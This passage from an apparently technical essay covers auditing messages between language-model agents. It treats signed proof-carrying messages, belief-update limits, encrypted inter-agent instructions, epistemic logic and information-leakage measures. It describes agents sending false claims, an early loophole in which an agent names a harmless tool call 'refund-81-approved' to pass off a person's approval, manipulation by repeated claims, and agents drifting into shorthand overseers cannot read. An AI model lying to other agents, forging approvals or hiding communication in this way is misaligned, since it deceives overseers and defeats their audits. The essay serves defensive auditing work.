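4. The signer signs the whole message, including the evidence, and adds the time and a number used only once. It signs only in the name of the agent that asked. It doesn't check whether the claims are true.
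5. The receiver's software checks the signature against keys it already trusts. It also checks that the message is meant for this receiver, that it is not a repeat, and that any authority it cites goes back to a named person's approval and covers the request. Then it checks the evidence for each claim.

A claim is *proven* if its evidence passes these checks and a record written by someone other than the agent confirms it. It is *unproven* if it has no evidence, if the only matching record is the agent's own report, or if the records show too little, such as an attempt to connect to a website when the claim is that the agent reached it. It has *failed* if it is malformed, if its evidence doesn't pass the checks, or if the records contradict it or contain nothing that matches it. One failed claim is enough to reject the message. A message with an unproven claim can go through, but the receiver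 should treat that claim as only the sender's word.

A true claim can still fail a check against the log. In Ghosh's tests, two honest claims to have reached a website failed because the site answered that the page did not exist, and the log recorded that answer as an error.

The current version of the protocol requires three linked records for a match: the approval, the request it answered, and the decision that the request was about. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so under an early draft an agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then claim that the person had approved the refund.

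The first version covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a particular file. It does not cover claims such as "The pump is faulty." The maintenance agent could prove that it wrote a certain inspection report, but not that the readings in it were right. In an audit of inferences, a proof therefore establishes one premise, and the auditor still has to work out what follows from it.

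Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages built from real tool runs, of which 712 were lies. The protocol accepted ten of the lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. Agent2Agent, Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 when used on its own. In all ten accepted lies, the evidence was genuine but out of date. Either a test had passed and then failed after a code change, or an agent had written a file and then overwritten it. The "hold" that arrived after the pump had been swapped has the same defect. Ghosh has designed but not yet tested a fix that requires the sender to include every record from the claimed event up to the moment of signing.

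These results are good, with some reservations. Ghosh set four targets in advance and missed two. Some lies got through, when the target was none, and 97.4% of honest claims with proper evidence were proven, when the target was at least 99%. In the first run, 23 of 687 lies got through. Ghosh then fixed three flaws and ran an enlarged set of cases, so the final figure comes partly from cases that had guided the repairs. Ghosh also designed both the protocol and the lies, and did all the runs on one computer.

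Trust in the records also depends on the signer, because whoever controls its key can forge any record. A sender still chooses which records to disclose, so a message made up entirely of proven claims can mislead by omission. The receivers in the tests were checking programs, and it is still untested whether a language model gives less weight to a claim labelled "unproven". An auditor would need to save that label as part of the model's context.

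### An explicit record of beliefs

Proof-carrying messages record what supports a claim, but not how the receiver interpreted it. Li and colleagues propose a system, EB-MAS, that records both. For each belief, it stores the belief's strength, the agent's uncertainty about it, links to the evidence, the reliability of the source, and a score for how vulnerable the belief is to manipulation. It also links each belief to the beliefs it depends on.

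A belief changes in three stages. First, a language model reads the incoming message, picks out the claim and its evidence, and proposes a change. The software then traces the evidence to its roots and checks it. Finally, the software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it back for checking or rejects it, and records the reasons. The largest change it allows in the strength of a belief is

$$B = \eta\, Q\,(1-u)(1-r),$$

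where *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the agent's uncertainty about the claim, *r* is the risk that the message is exerting undue influence (through urgency or mere repetition, for example), and η sets the overall scale. The system also compares the total change over several rounds with the total evidence, so that a source can't build up a belief by many small steps.

An auditor should distinguish the stored strength of a belief from the inference the message permits. Suppose belief strength is a probability, the receiver is at 0.50 when "hold" arrives, and the message supports a rise to 0.80. With η = 1, *Q* = 0.9, *u* = 0.8 and *r* = 0, the limit on the change is 0.18, so the system stores 0.68. The formula also seems to treat uncertainty the wrong way round, because it lets the least certain agents change their beliefs the least, whereas under Bayes' rule agents with little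 earlier evidence usually change theirs the most.

The most relevant test used GPT-4o mini over four rounds of messages. Some attacks repeated a claim that had a single origin, and others made gradual changes through a trusted source. Without protection, the agent adopted an unsafe update in 74 of 240 cases. A list of trusted sources reduced this to 24, and the full system reduced it to zero. The full system also blocked none of the 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. When Li and colleagues removed the checks for shared origins and for accumulated change, unsafe updates rose back to 74. They removed both checks at once, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

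The zero is less surprising because the attacks were the kinds those two checks look for. Li and colleagues list forged origins, corrupted source registers and tampering with stored memory among the tests still to be done. For an auditor, a more basic gap is that no test compared the strength of a recorded belief with what the agent then did. A language model proposes the entries, and the agent may act on something else in its context. Until someone tests an entry against the agent's behaviour, it is best treated as another belief attributed to the agent.

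### Cost, encryption and shorthand

Saving every context takes much less storage if the record keeps only what each step added, removed or rewrote. The harness sends the whole context to the model again at every step, so an agent whose context grows steadily to 100,000 tokens over 200 steps sends about 10 million tokens in all, or roughly 40 megabytes at four bytes per token. Most of that is repetition, and the changes alone take up about 400 kilobytes. Proofs add to the record's size. In Ghosh's tests, a message with one proven claim was typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about 7 to 13 times its size without the proof. Confidentiality is probably a bigger problem than storage, since full contexts can contain customers' data and passwords. Ghosh's signer can store a fingerprint of a tool's inputs in place of the inputs, but an auditor then needs someone to supply the originals.

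Encryption can make the messages in the record unreadable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since early June 2026, OpenAI's programming tool Codex has encrypted the instructions that a main agent gives its subagents. Users now see an unreadable string in the session history instead of the task. *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions*, an article on the French site Developpez, says the encryption applies when an agent starts a subagent, sends a message or assigns a follow-up task. Only OpenAI can decrypt the text.

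OpenAI had given no reason when The Decoder published its article. Some users suspected that the company wanted to stop competitors from training on the messages, though The Decoder considered privacy an equally plausible reason. By then, OpenAI had apparently made the messages readable again for GPT-5.5, but not for two of the three versions of GPT-5.6.

The developer Ignat Remizov complained about the loss of the audit trail in *Regression* (2026), a bug report to OpenAI. According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026), he proposed keeping the encryption but storing a readable copy of each message alongside the encrypted one. That would give auditors most of what they need, provided the copy matches what the subagent receives. Remizov's own version of the software also limits messages to 8 KiB to control storage use, so an auditor would have to find out what happens to longer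 ones. According to a later post by Vaughan (2026), the bug report was still open on 27 July, with no official response from OpenAI.

Without the readable copy, an auditor can see what a subagent did but can't work out what its instructions permitted it to infer. The auditor might still replay the subagent with and without the encrypted message, but couldn't change the message's wording.

Agents can also make messages unreadable without encryption. Reid and colleagues include communication that drifts beyond human understanding among the failures of multi-agent systems. Suppose the maintenance agent stops writing "hold" and starts writing "K7". A good record may still help the auditor work out what can be inferred from "K7", because a permitted inference depends on when the sender uses a message, not how it looks. If "K7" followed 16 of 20 inspections of faulty pumps and 4 of 20 inspections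 of sound ones, its estimated likelihood ratio is 4, the same as for "hold". Forty inspections give only a rough estimate, and they don't show how the receiver understands the term. To find that out, the auditor needs the receiver's context from the first time "K7" appeared, including any message that explained it. Shorthand made of ordinary words is harder to deal with because nothing in the log would alert the auditor to it.

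### What to record at each level of access

How much anyone can record depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls all the agents. Under *federated governance*, several organisations bring agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

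An organisation in the singular tier can in principle record everything, although its model supplier may still withhold part of the record, as Codex shows. In the federated tier, each organisation usually has only its own agents' contexts. If the maintenance agent belongs to a contractor, the plant's owner can save what the receiver read, but needs the contractor's records to check how often "hold" follows a fault. The common rules would have to require the contractor to keep those records and hand them over after an incident. Proof-carrying messages could help because they let a receiver check particular events without seeing the sender's whole log. In an open environment, there may be nobody to ask for the sender's records.

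| What the auditor can reach | Minimum record | What the auditor still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Messages only | Every message word for word, with its authenticated sender, its receiver, the times of sending and delivery, and any proofs | The senders' policies, and the receivers' priors and contexts |
| One organisation's agents among others | The same, plus those agents' full contexts, model versions and settings at every step | The policies and priors of everyone else's agents |
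| All the agents, through a model supplier | The same for every agent, plus what each sender had observed, the versions of memory and shared files, and the origin of each claim | That the supplier ran the model and settings it named |
| All the agents and the models' weights | The same, plus the exact weights, the exact sequence of tokens and the software that ran the model | How the model's internal activity relates to its beliefs |

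Auditors with access to a model's weights usually don't need to store its internal activity during the run. They can recompute it later from the same weights and tokens, apart from small numerical differences.

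## Working out what a message lets its receiver know

Once the auditor has the record, they compute what each message allowed its receiver to infer. If the senders follow fixed rules, this often requires no probabilities. The auditor lists every situation compatible with what the receiver had seen and strikes out those in which the sender would not have sent the message. The receiver then *knows* whatever is true in all the situations that remain. Logicians call such situations *possible worlds*.

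A message rules out a possible world if the sender would not have sent it in that world. Being false there is not enough, because a sender that might lie could still have sent it, so a false message can rule out nothing. In the pump example, neither "hold" nor silence rules out either state of the pump, because the maintenance agent sometimes sends "hold" about a sound pump and sometimes stays silent about a faulty one. A receiver that assigns a probability of 0.80 to a fault therefore still doesn't know, in this strict sense, that the pump is faulty. If the maintenance agent never sent "hold" about a sound pump, every receiver that understood the policy would know this on receiving "hold", whether its prior probability of a fault was 0.5 or 0.1.

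### Three files under review

Three agents have each submitted a file for review. Each agent can see whether the other two files failed but can't see its own result. Files 1 and 2 failed and file 3 passed, which we write as 110, using 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. There are eight possible worlds, from 000 to 111. Each agent starts out considering two of them possible, which differ only in whether its own file failed.

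A coordinator posts "at least one file failed" in a channel that all three agents read. In each round, it then asks them whether they can tell their own results, and they all answer at the same time.

1. The announcement strikes out 000 and leaves seven worlds.
2. In the first round nobody can tell. If only one file had failed, its owner would have seen two passes and known that the failure was its own. The round therefore strikes out 100, 010 and 001, leaving 110, 101, 011 and 111.
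3. Agent 1 sees that file 2 failed and file 3 passed, so it was considering 110 and 010. Only 110 is left, and agent 1 knows that its file failed. Agent 2 was considering 110 and 100, and now knows the same about its own.
4. In the second round agents 1 and 2 say that they can tell. Agent 3 was still considering 110 and 111. In 111 nobody could have told yet, so agent 3 learns that its file passed.

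| Stage | Worlds left | Agent 1 considers | Agent 2 considers | Agent 3 considers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 8 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After the announcement | 7 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After the first round | 4 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| After the second round | 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The first two rows list the same worlds for every agent. The announcement told nobody anything new about the files, since each agent could already see a failed one. Yet without it the agents would never have found out their results. Halpern and Moses (1990) prove this in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* for the general version of the puzzle, in which children have mud on their foreheads. With three files, as long as 000 remains possible, every agent is undecided between two worlds, whichever of the eight worlds is the actual one. The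 agents would therefore answer "Nobody can tell" in all eight worlds, so that answer rules out none of them, however often the coordinator asks.

The announcement changed what agent 1 knew about agent 2's knowledge. Agent 1 considered 010 possible, and in 010 agent 2 would have seen two passes and not known that any file had failed. Halpern and Moses add that telling each child privately, without the others noticing, would not have helped. Agents can therefore infer different things from the same words depending on whether they were sent in a shared channel or in three private messages, so the record has to show how they were sent.

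The agents would have learned just as much from silence as from "nobody can tell", provided they knew that the round was over and that anyone who could tell would have spoken. Both conditions are part of the protocol, and the result depends on everyone knowing the protocol. Suppose the true world is 010, and agent 2 sees two passes but fails to work out that its own file must have failed, so it says nothing. Agent 1 then strikes out 010 and wrongly concludes that file 1 failed. Agent 3 also strikes out 010 and wrongly concludes that file 3 failed. Both reasoned correctly from what they took the protocol to be.

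### The formal definition

In *Common knowledge revisited*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) set out the standard way to define "knows" precisely for a system of communicating agents. At each moment, every agent has a *local state*, which encodes the information available to it, and the environment has a state that covers everything else relevant. Together these states make up the *global state*. A *run* is one possible complete history of the global state, and a *system* is the set of all runs that could occur.

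A *point* (*r*, *m*) is the moment *m* in the run *r*. Agent *i* can't distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both, written (*r*, *m*) ∼ᵢ (*r*′, *m*′). An *interpreted system*, $\mathcal{I}$, is a system together with a rule that determines which basic facts are true in each global state. Agent *i* knows a claim φ at a point if φ is true at every point it can't distinguish from that one:

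$$(\mathcal{I}, r, m) \models K_i\varphi \quad\text{iff}\quad (\mathcal{I}, r', m') \models \varphi \text{ for all } (r', m') \sim_i (r, m).$$

For a language-model agent, the natural choice of local state is the exact text in its context, which is one reason the record has to include that text. The set of runs reflects the message policies. If the sender would not have sent a message in some run, the receiver's context in that run does not contain it, so the receiver can tell that run from the actual one, and the definition rules it out without a separate step.

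The same notation covers groups. *E*φ means that everyone knows φ, and *E*²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge, *C*φ, requires *E*ᵏφ for every *k*. Before the coordinator's announcement, all three agents knew that at least one file had failed (*E*), but they did not all know that everyone knew it (*E*²). Agents 1 and 2 could find out their results only if *E*² held. The announcement gave the group *C*, which is stronger than *E*².

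A group has *distributed knowledge* of a claim if someone who knew everything its members know would know it. Agents 1 and 2 could see all three files between them, so they had distributed knowledge of every result from the start. If each had sent the other one message, the coordinator's announcement and the first round would have been unnecessary. An auditor can use distributed knowledge to distinguish a lack of information from poor communication. If a team never had distributed knowledge of the answer, better messages between its members could not have produced it.

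### Public and private messages

Listing every run in advance is laborious. *Dynamic epistemic logic* instead starts from a set of worlds and calculates how each message changes it. A public announcement deletes worlds, as in the three-file example. For messages that only some agents see, *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) describes a second structure, the *action model*. It lists the events that might have taken place, each event's precondition, and which events each agent can't tell apart. The *product update* then pairs every world with every event whose precondition holds there. If an agent can't tell two worlds apart and can't tell two events apart, it can't tell the resulting pairs apart.

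*Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Communication Actions* (Benevides and Lima, 2019) gives an example in which three players hold one card each, and player *a* shows hers to *b* while *c* watches without seeing its face. Pairing the six possible deals with the three cards *a* might show gives 18 combinations, but only six are possible because *a* holds only one card in each deal. Player *c* learns nothing about the deal, but knows that *b* now knows it.

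Private messages can also enlarge the model. Suppose that, before the coordinator's announcement, agent 3 may have told agent 1 privately that file 1 failed, and agent 2 can't see whether it did. Pairing each of the eight worlds with the two possible events, message sent or not sent, gives 16 pairs. Agent 3 doesn't lie, so the four pairs in which it sent the message but file 1 passed are ruled out, leaving 12.

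Now suppose agent 3 did send the tip. In the first round, agent 1 says it can tell. If agent 2 allows for a tip, it recognizes that agent 1 either saw two passes or was told, so it learns nothing about its own file. If a tip has not occurred to agent 2, it wrongly concludes that agent 1 saw two passes and that file 2 therefore passed. An auditor with access to only the public channel would see agent 1 claim knowledge it apparently could not have had, and might mistake this for a lucky guess.

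### Chains of messages

In the 1980s the computer scientists K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra showed that when agents share no clock and a message can take any length of time, an agent can learn of an event at another agent only through a chain of messages from that agent to the first. For A to know that B knows what C saw, the chain has to run from C through B to A. An agent can't learn from silence, as it could in the three-file example, because a message might still be on its way.

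Kane and Naumov (2013) prove a related result about what each message in a single line reveals in *Epistemic Logic for Communication Chains*. Their example is a game in which one player picks a four-letter word and each later player may change at most one letter before passing it on. If the words are "byte", "bite" and "cite", anyone who knows the first can rule out "book" as the third, since two changes are not enough to reach it. Anyone who knows the second word can rule it out too. In general, if a message reveals something about one end of the line, every message between it and that end reveals the same thing.

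An auditor can start with the vaguest message in a chain. Suppose a maintenance agent reports a cracked casing to a dispatcher. The dispatcher writes "pump 4 needs attention" to the receiver, and would have written the same about a worn filter. Neither the receiver nor any later agent can know from this chain that the casing is cracked. If the receiver orders a new casing anyway, it guessed or had another source, and the auditor should look for a channel missing from the record.

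### Why lost messages prevent common knowledge

Two generals will win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. General A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. But A doesn't know that it did, and B, aware of this, can't count on A to attack. B can send an acknowledgement, but then B doesn't know whether that arrived. Every further acknowledgement leaves its sender with the same doubt, so no number of them can assure the generals that they will attack together.

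Halpern and Moses showed that if the generals follow fixed rules and never attack without having communicated, they can reliably attack together only when it is common knowledge that they are attacking. If any message might fail to arrive, communication can't make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have been so without it. So if the rules never let one general attack alone, neither general ever attacks.

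Guaranteed delivery does not by itself give two agents common knowledge of a message. Fagin and colleagues consider a channel on which every message arrives within a fixed time, say five seconds, but may arrive sooner. Alice sends Bob a message that doesn't state when she sent it. After five seconds, Alice knows that Bob knows she sent it. After ten seconds, she knows that Bob knows that Alice knows that Bob knows, and each further round takes another five. They never reach common knowledge, even if the maximum delay is a nanosecond. But if they use the same clock and the message includes its sending time, they have common knowledge five seconds after that time.

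Agents that read mailbox files whenever their loops reach that step usually have no such limit on delivery, so they can't strictly meet the common-knowledge condition of Aumann's theorem. This often doesn't matter, because many tasks need only a few levels, such as the two that the agents with failed files needed. An auditor should work out how many levels a task required and check the record for those.

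### What epistemic model checkers do

Anything much larger than three files is too tedious to work through by hand, but *model checking* can do it automatically. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) defines model checking as taking a model, one of its worlds and a formula, and returning "yes" or "no". The basic procedure starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works upwards, marking every world in which each part is true.

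Two long-standing tools for this are MCMAS, from Imperial College London, and MCK, from the University of New South Wales. An MCMAS user describes each agent's possible local states, the actions its rules allow in each state, and how the states change, then adds the starting states and the formulas to check. MCMAS generates the reachable states from this description, so the user doesn't have to list the worlds, and reports whether each formula holds. For many formulas it can also produce a run that shows why. MCK works from a similar description and lets the user choose how much the agents remember, from only what they currently observe to everything they have observed. That choice matters for agents whose harness cuts old text from the context.

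For the three files, an auditor could ask whether agent 3 knows after the first round that agent 1 can tell its own result. Agent 3 does not know this, because it still considers 111 possible, and in that case agent 1 couldn't tell.

The basic procedure's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the formula and the size of the model, but the model can be very large. With *n* yes-or-no facts there can be 2ⁿ states, even for one agent, so three files give 8 states and thirty give about a billion, before the auditor adds any private messages. Storing sets of states compactly helps a good deal but doesn't remove this growth. It is usually better to model only the facts that bear on the question and the few messages in dispute.

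A "yes" is also only as reliable as the description the user wrote. Neither tool reads a log of prose messages, so the auditor has to decide which situations would have led an agent to write "pump 4 needs attention".

### Letting an agent act only on what it knows

Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, propose using a symbolic model of knowledge while the agents run. A language model suggests an action, and a separate program, the *Guard*, permits it only if the action's conditions, including any about what agents know, hold in the symbolic model, regardless of how confident the language model is.

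The mathematics covers a simple setting called gossip. Each agent starts with one secret, and two agents who call each other exchange all the secrets they have. A condition might be that agent *a* may call *b* only if *a* does not yet know *b*'s secret. The Guard then permits the first such call and refuses a second. The possible worlds are histories of calls. An agent can't distinguish two histories that gave it the same view, which includes what it learned in each call as well as whom it spoke to. Each agent also gives every history a positive weight, its "lottery", from which its probabilities follow. It knows a claim if its probability is 1. Nasiri and colleagues call the result an *epistemic lottery gossip model*, and they give proof sketches for three main results:

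- **The weights don't affect knowledge.** A claim has probability 1 exactly when it is true in every history the agent can't rule out, so one set of positive weights gives the same knowledge as any other. Changing the weights never changes a Guard's decision.
- **A program can always decide whether to permit a call**, for a narrow class of conditions. These can mention who has which secret and what an agent knows about that, but not what one agent knows about another's knowledge.
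- **Progress has an expected time limit**, under strong assumptions. If the task is at most *B* steps from completion, the language model picks a suitable permitted call with probability at least ε each time, and nothing else undoes progress, the expected number of attempts is at most *B*/ε. With six steps and a probability of one quarter, that is 24.

The result about weights is useful when agents don't share a prior. Two agents with the same view know the same things however differently they weigh the histories, as long as neither gives a possible history zero weight. But a Guard that ignores weights can't enforce the pump rule, because that rule depends on whether a probability exceeds 0.4. The proofs don't cover such conditions.

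Nasiri and colleagues report no tests. They describe the architecture's benefits as hypotheses and say that limited experiments are under way. The proofs cover only calls. The architecture includes free-form messages and announcements but doesn't define how they affect the symbolic model, so the proposal doesn't yet apply to most of what language-model agents send each other.

### Ideal reasoners and false beliefs

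The agents in all these models are ideal reasoners. According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, this means that an agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows. Language models fall well short of that. Chu and Shen's receiver, for example, got some answers wrong even though it had the complete table. When applied to a language model, the formula *K*ᵢφ therefore means that agent *i* has enough information to infer φ, though it may not have done so.

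The assumption does more damage when agents rely on each other's reasoning, as agents 1 and 3 did when agent 2 missed its own failure. An auditor can allow for this by including lapses in the message policy. Suppose an agent that sees two passes mistakenly stays silent one time in five. Silence is then possible in 010, so in the original example agent 1 can no longer rule out that world and no longer knows that its file failed. It can still draw a probabilistic conclusion, because silence is certain in 110 but has a probability of 0.2 in 010, a likelihood ratio of 5. If agent 1 considered the two worlds equally likely beforehand, it should put the probability that its file failed at 0.83. With lapses possible, the conclusion again depends on the prior, which the auditor may not know.

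False beliefs require a different model. By definition, an agent with knowledge always considers the actual world possible, so whatever it knows is true. When agent 2 didn't think of a private tip, it wrongly concluded that file 2 had passed, so its conclusion can't be knowledge. Models of belief usually don't require the agent to consider the actual world possible. They still require it to consider at least one world possible and to be right about its own beliefs. In such a model, agent 2 considers only world 100 possible, although the actual world is 110.

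Striking out worlds stops working if the coordinator next announces that file 2 failed, because this removes world 100 and leaves agent 2 with none. Since agent 2 believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers, it now believes everything, including that file 2 both passed and failed. A sensible agent would instead give up the assumption that nobody had tipped off agent 1. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that there is no established theory of how to revise a model of several agents' beliefs in such cases, although the theory of updating knowledge is well understood. They adapt the standard requirements for revising one agent's beliefs and show that a simple method meets all the basic ones. The method fails one of the additional requirements for repeated revisions.

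Until there is such a theory, an auditor can keep two models, one built from the record and one from what the agent seems to have assumed. Agent 2's conclusion that its file had passed is justified in its own model but not in the one built from the record, which includes the tip. The auditor can then report that agent 2 was wrong about who could talk to whom, and the repair is to tell it about the private channel.

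## Bounding what a message reveals when the receiver's prior is unknown

An auditor may know how the maintenance agent chooses its messages but not how likely the receiver thought a fault was before the message arrived. The auditor then can't compute the receiver's posterior, but can still work out how strongly the message counts as evidence of a fault, which posteriors would have been reasonable, and the most that any receiver could have gained.

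### Ranges of priors

"Hold" has a likelihood ratio of 4 whatever the receiver's prior, and that ratio limits how far the message can move anyone. For a ratio *r* above 1, the largest possible rise in probability is

$$\frac{\sqrt{r}-1}{\sqrt{r}+1},$$

which for "hold" is one third, the rise from 1/3 to 2/3. If a receiver went from 0.2 to 0.9 on reading "hold", either it overreacted or something else persuaded it.

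The auditor can often narrow the prior to a range. A higher prior always gives a higher posterior, so the two ends of that range are enough to bound the posterior. Suppose the plant's fault records would justify any prior from 0.1 to 0.5. After "hold", the posterior should lie between 0.31 and 0.80. That range includes the threshold of 0.4, so the auditor can't tell whether the receiver should have stopped the pump. If the records rule out priors below 0.2, the posterior range becomes 0.50 to 0.80, and the receiver should have stopped the pump. Any prior between 1/7 and 8/11 (roughly 0.15 to 0.72) leads to the same two actions, stopping after "hold" and running after silence, so an auditor who is confident that the prior lay in that range doesn't need to narrow it further.

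Evidence can widen the range as well as narrow it. One "hold" increases its width from 0.40 to 0.49, and a second, independent "hold" reduces the width to 0.30, with the range running from 0.64 to 0.94. A range that starts as 0 to 1 stays 0 to 1 however many messages arrive. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting range, and an audit should state where that range came from.

The receiver that had the message policy backwards updated from 0.5 to 0.2, well outside the range. To allow for such receivers, the auditor needs a range of likelihood ratios as well as a range of priors.

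### Estimating the message policy by sampling

An auditor can estimate the 0.8 and 0.2 by replaying the maintenance agent from saved contexts in which the pump's true condition is on record, with the same model version and settings, and counting how often it sends "hold". The sender's instructions are a poor source for these numbers. The replays should cover many different inspections, since a hundred replays of one inspection show only how the agent reacts to that one.

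Suppose the agent sends "hold" in 80 of 100 replays with a faulty pump and 20 of 100 with a sound one. The estimated ratio is 4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.7 to 6.0. A receiver with a prior of 0.1 should then end with a posterior between 0.23 and 0.40, a range just narrow enough to establish that it should leave the pump running. With only 20 replays of each kind, the confidence interval for the ratio would run from 1.6 to 9.9.

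If the agent never sends "hold" in 100 replays with a sound pump, the true rate at which it does so could still be as high as 3%. The ratio is then probably above about 27, but that isn't enough to conclude that "hold" proves a fault.

Free text makes sampling harder because there are so many possible messages. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows that the number of samples needed to estimate its measure of leakage, described below, grows nearly in proportion to the number of different messages. The number of samples also grows without limit as the rarest situation becomes rarer. An auditor who can replay the sender can choose how often each situation comes up, which solves the problem of rare situations for any situation the auditor thinks of.

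For the first problem, the auditor can group messages, for instance into those that report a fault, those that report none and the rest. The true leakage of the groups is never higher than that of the messages, so a low value for the groups doesn't show that the messages leak little. For example, the maintenance agent might write "hold" about worn seals and "please hold" about cracked casings, a difference that is lost if both messages fall in the same group.

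### Three measures of leakage

*Leakage* is the amount by which a message improves a receiver's ability to guess something it was not told. Most ways of measuring this improvement require knowing the whole message policy, meaning the probability of every message in every situation.

The oldest measure is *mutual information*, the average fall in the receiver's uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

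$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 at even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. *Shannon capacity* is the largest mutual information that any prior can give. For the pump, an even prior gives the largest value:

$$C = 1 - H(0.2) = 1 - 0.722 = 0.278 \text{ bits}.$$

Capacity measures how much two cooperating agents could communicate. If the sender could choose freely which pump to report on, the two could agree on a code and reliably pass nearly 278 bits in 1,000 messages. Issa and colleagues recommend capacity for this kind of covert channel but consider it unsuitable when the sender is not trying to reveal anything, because a receiver can then gain a lot from guesses that are far from reliable.

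Mutual information also describes the long run, while a receiver may see only one message. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) gives this as the reason for a measure proposed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith, *min-entropy leakage*. It compares the chance that the receiver's single best guess is right before and after the message. With *s* for the situation and *m* for the message,

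$$L = \log_2 \frac{\sum_m \max_s P(s)\,P(m\mid s)}{\max_s P(s)}.$$

From an even prior, the chance of guessing the pump's condition correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6, or 0.68 bits. If the prior probability of a fault is 0.1, the best guess is "sound" whether or not "hold" arrives, so the leakage is zero, even though "hold" triples the probability of a fault. The receiver's action can also change when the leakage is zero. If the prior is 0.15, "hold" raises the probability of a fault to 0.41, and the receiver should stop the pump, although it would still guess that the pump is sound.

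Issa and colleagues remove the dependence on the prior. They suppose that the auditor doesn't know what the receiver wants to guess, and allow it to be anything that depends on the sender's situation, even partly at random. *Maximal leakage* is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the message could improve any such guess. They prove that this equals

$$\mathcal{L} = \log_2 \sum_m \max_s P(m \mid s),$$

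where *s* ranges over the situations that the prior leaves possible. For the pump, the sum is 0.8 for "hold" plus 0.8 for silence, or 1.6 again.

A receiver with a prior of 0.1 could gain that much when guessing which of ten equally likely conditions a pump is in, if one condition is faulty and nine are sound. Guessing the fault after "hold" and any of the sound conditions after silence makes the receiver right 16% of the time, compared with 10% without a message.

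A result known as the "miracle" theorem extends this limit from guessing to any non-negative score, so the message can't multiply the receiver's expected score by more than 1.6. If the score is 10 minus the cost of the receiver's decision about the pump, a receiver with an even prior expects 6 without the message and 7 with it, a factor of 1.17.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a second agent inspects the same pump independently, with the same message policy. From an even prior, the chance of guessing the pump's condition was 0.80 after one inspection, and after two it is still 0.80. In 68% of cases the two inspections agree, and the best guess is then right 94% of the time. In the other 32% they cancel out, which leaves the receiver at 50%. The average of the two is exactly what one inspection gave. (A third inspection would break the ties and raise it to 0.90.)

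Two matching "hold" messages nevertheless have a combined likelihood ratio of 16, which takes the even-prior receiver to 0.94.

| Quantity | What the auditor has to know | One inspection | Two inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of "hold" from every inspection | How probable "hold" is in each condition | 4 | 16 |
| Posterior after those messages | The same, plus a range of priors (here 0.1 to 0.5) | 0.31 to 0.80 | 0.64 to 0.94 |
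| Shannon capacity | The whole message policy | 0.278 bits | 0.461 bits |
| Chance of a right guess from an even prior | The whole policy and the prior | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Maximal leakage, as a factor | The whole policy and which conditions are possible | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A second "hold" takes the low-prior receiver past the threshold for stopping the pump. The receiver with an even prior also benefits, since its expected cost falls from 3 to 2.84. But an auditor who relied on either of the last two rows would conclude that the second inspection revealed nothing.

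Maximal leakage can understate a leak even more when the message is rare. Suppose a sender forwards the entire inspection log in one of every 1,000 cases of a faulty pump and otherwise sends nothing. Maximal leakage limits the receiver's gain to a factor of at most 1.001, which looks negligible, but a receiver that gets the log is certain of the fault. Issa and colleagues accept this deliberately, because their measure is for designers who can tolerate a serious leak if it is improbable enough.

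Mutual information can even rank two leaks in the wrong order. In an example that Issa and colleagues take from Smith, one program reveals a secret completely one time in eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing, while another always reveals a small part of it. By mutual information, the first leaks about 8.2 bits of a 64-bit key and the second leaks 9. But an attacker who sees the first program's output has a better than one-in-eight chance of guessing the whole key, compared with about one in 36 quadrillion for the second.

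When even one revealing message is unacceptable, Issa and colleagues assume the worst message and the worst prior. This gives the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, a measure computer scientists already used under the name *local differential privacy*. For the pump, the largest ratio is 4, so the measure is 2 bits. An auditor investigating an incident will usually want the likelihood ratio, because the message has already arrived and there is no reason to average it with others the sender might have sent.

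No measure in bits shows how much a secret matters. Issa and colleagues point out that maximal leakage is one bit if Alice reveals whether she has a stigmatised disease, and also one bit if she reveals whether she was born on an even-numbered day.

### Harmless messages that combine

Two agents each hold a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The secret is whether the bits differ. As with Chu and Shen's connectors, either bit alone has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the secret, but a receiver that gets both can work out the secret.

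Multiplying the two ratios would give 1, which is wrong. Multiplication is valid only if the messages are independent once the answer is fixed, as the two inspections were. Here, anyone who knows the secret and one bit can work out the other. Issa and colleagues define a conditional form of maximal leakage, which measures what a message adds for a receiver that already has other information. The second bit leaks nothing about the secret by itself, but it leaks one full bit to a receiver that has the first. The auditor therefore has to compute what a receiver could infer from everything in its context, not from one message at a time.

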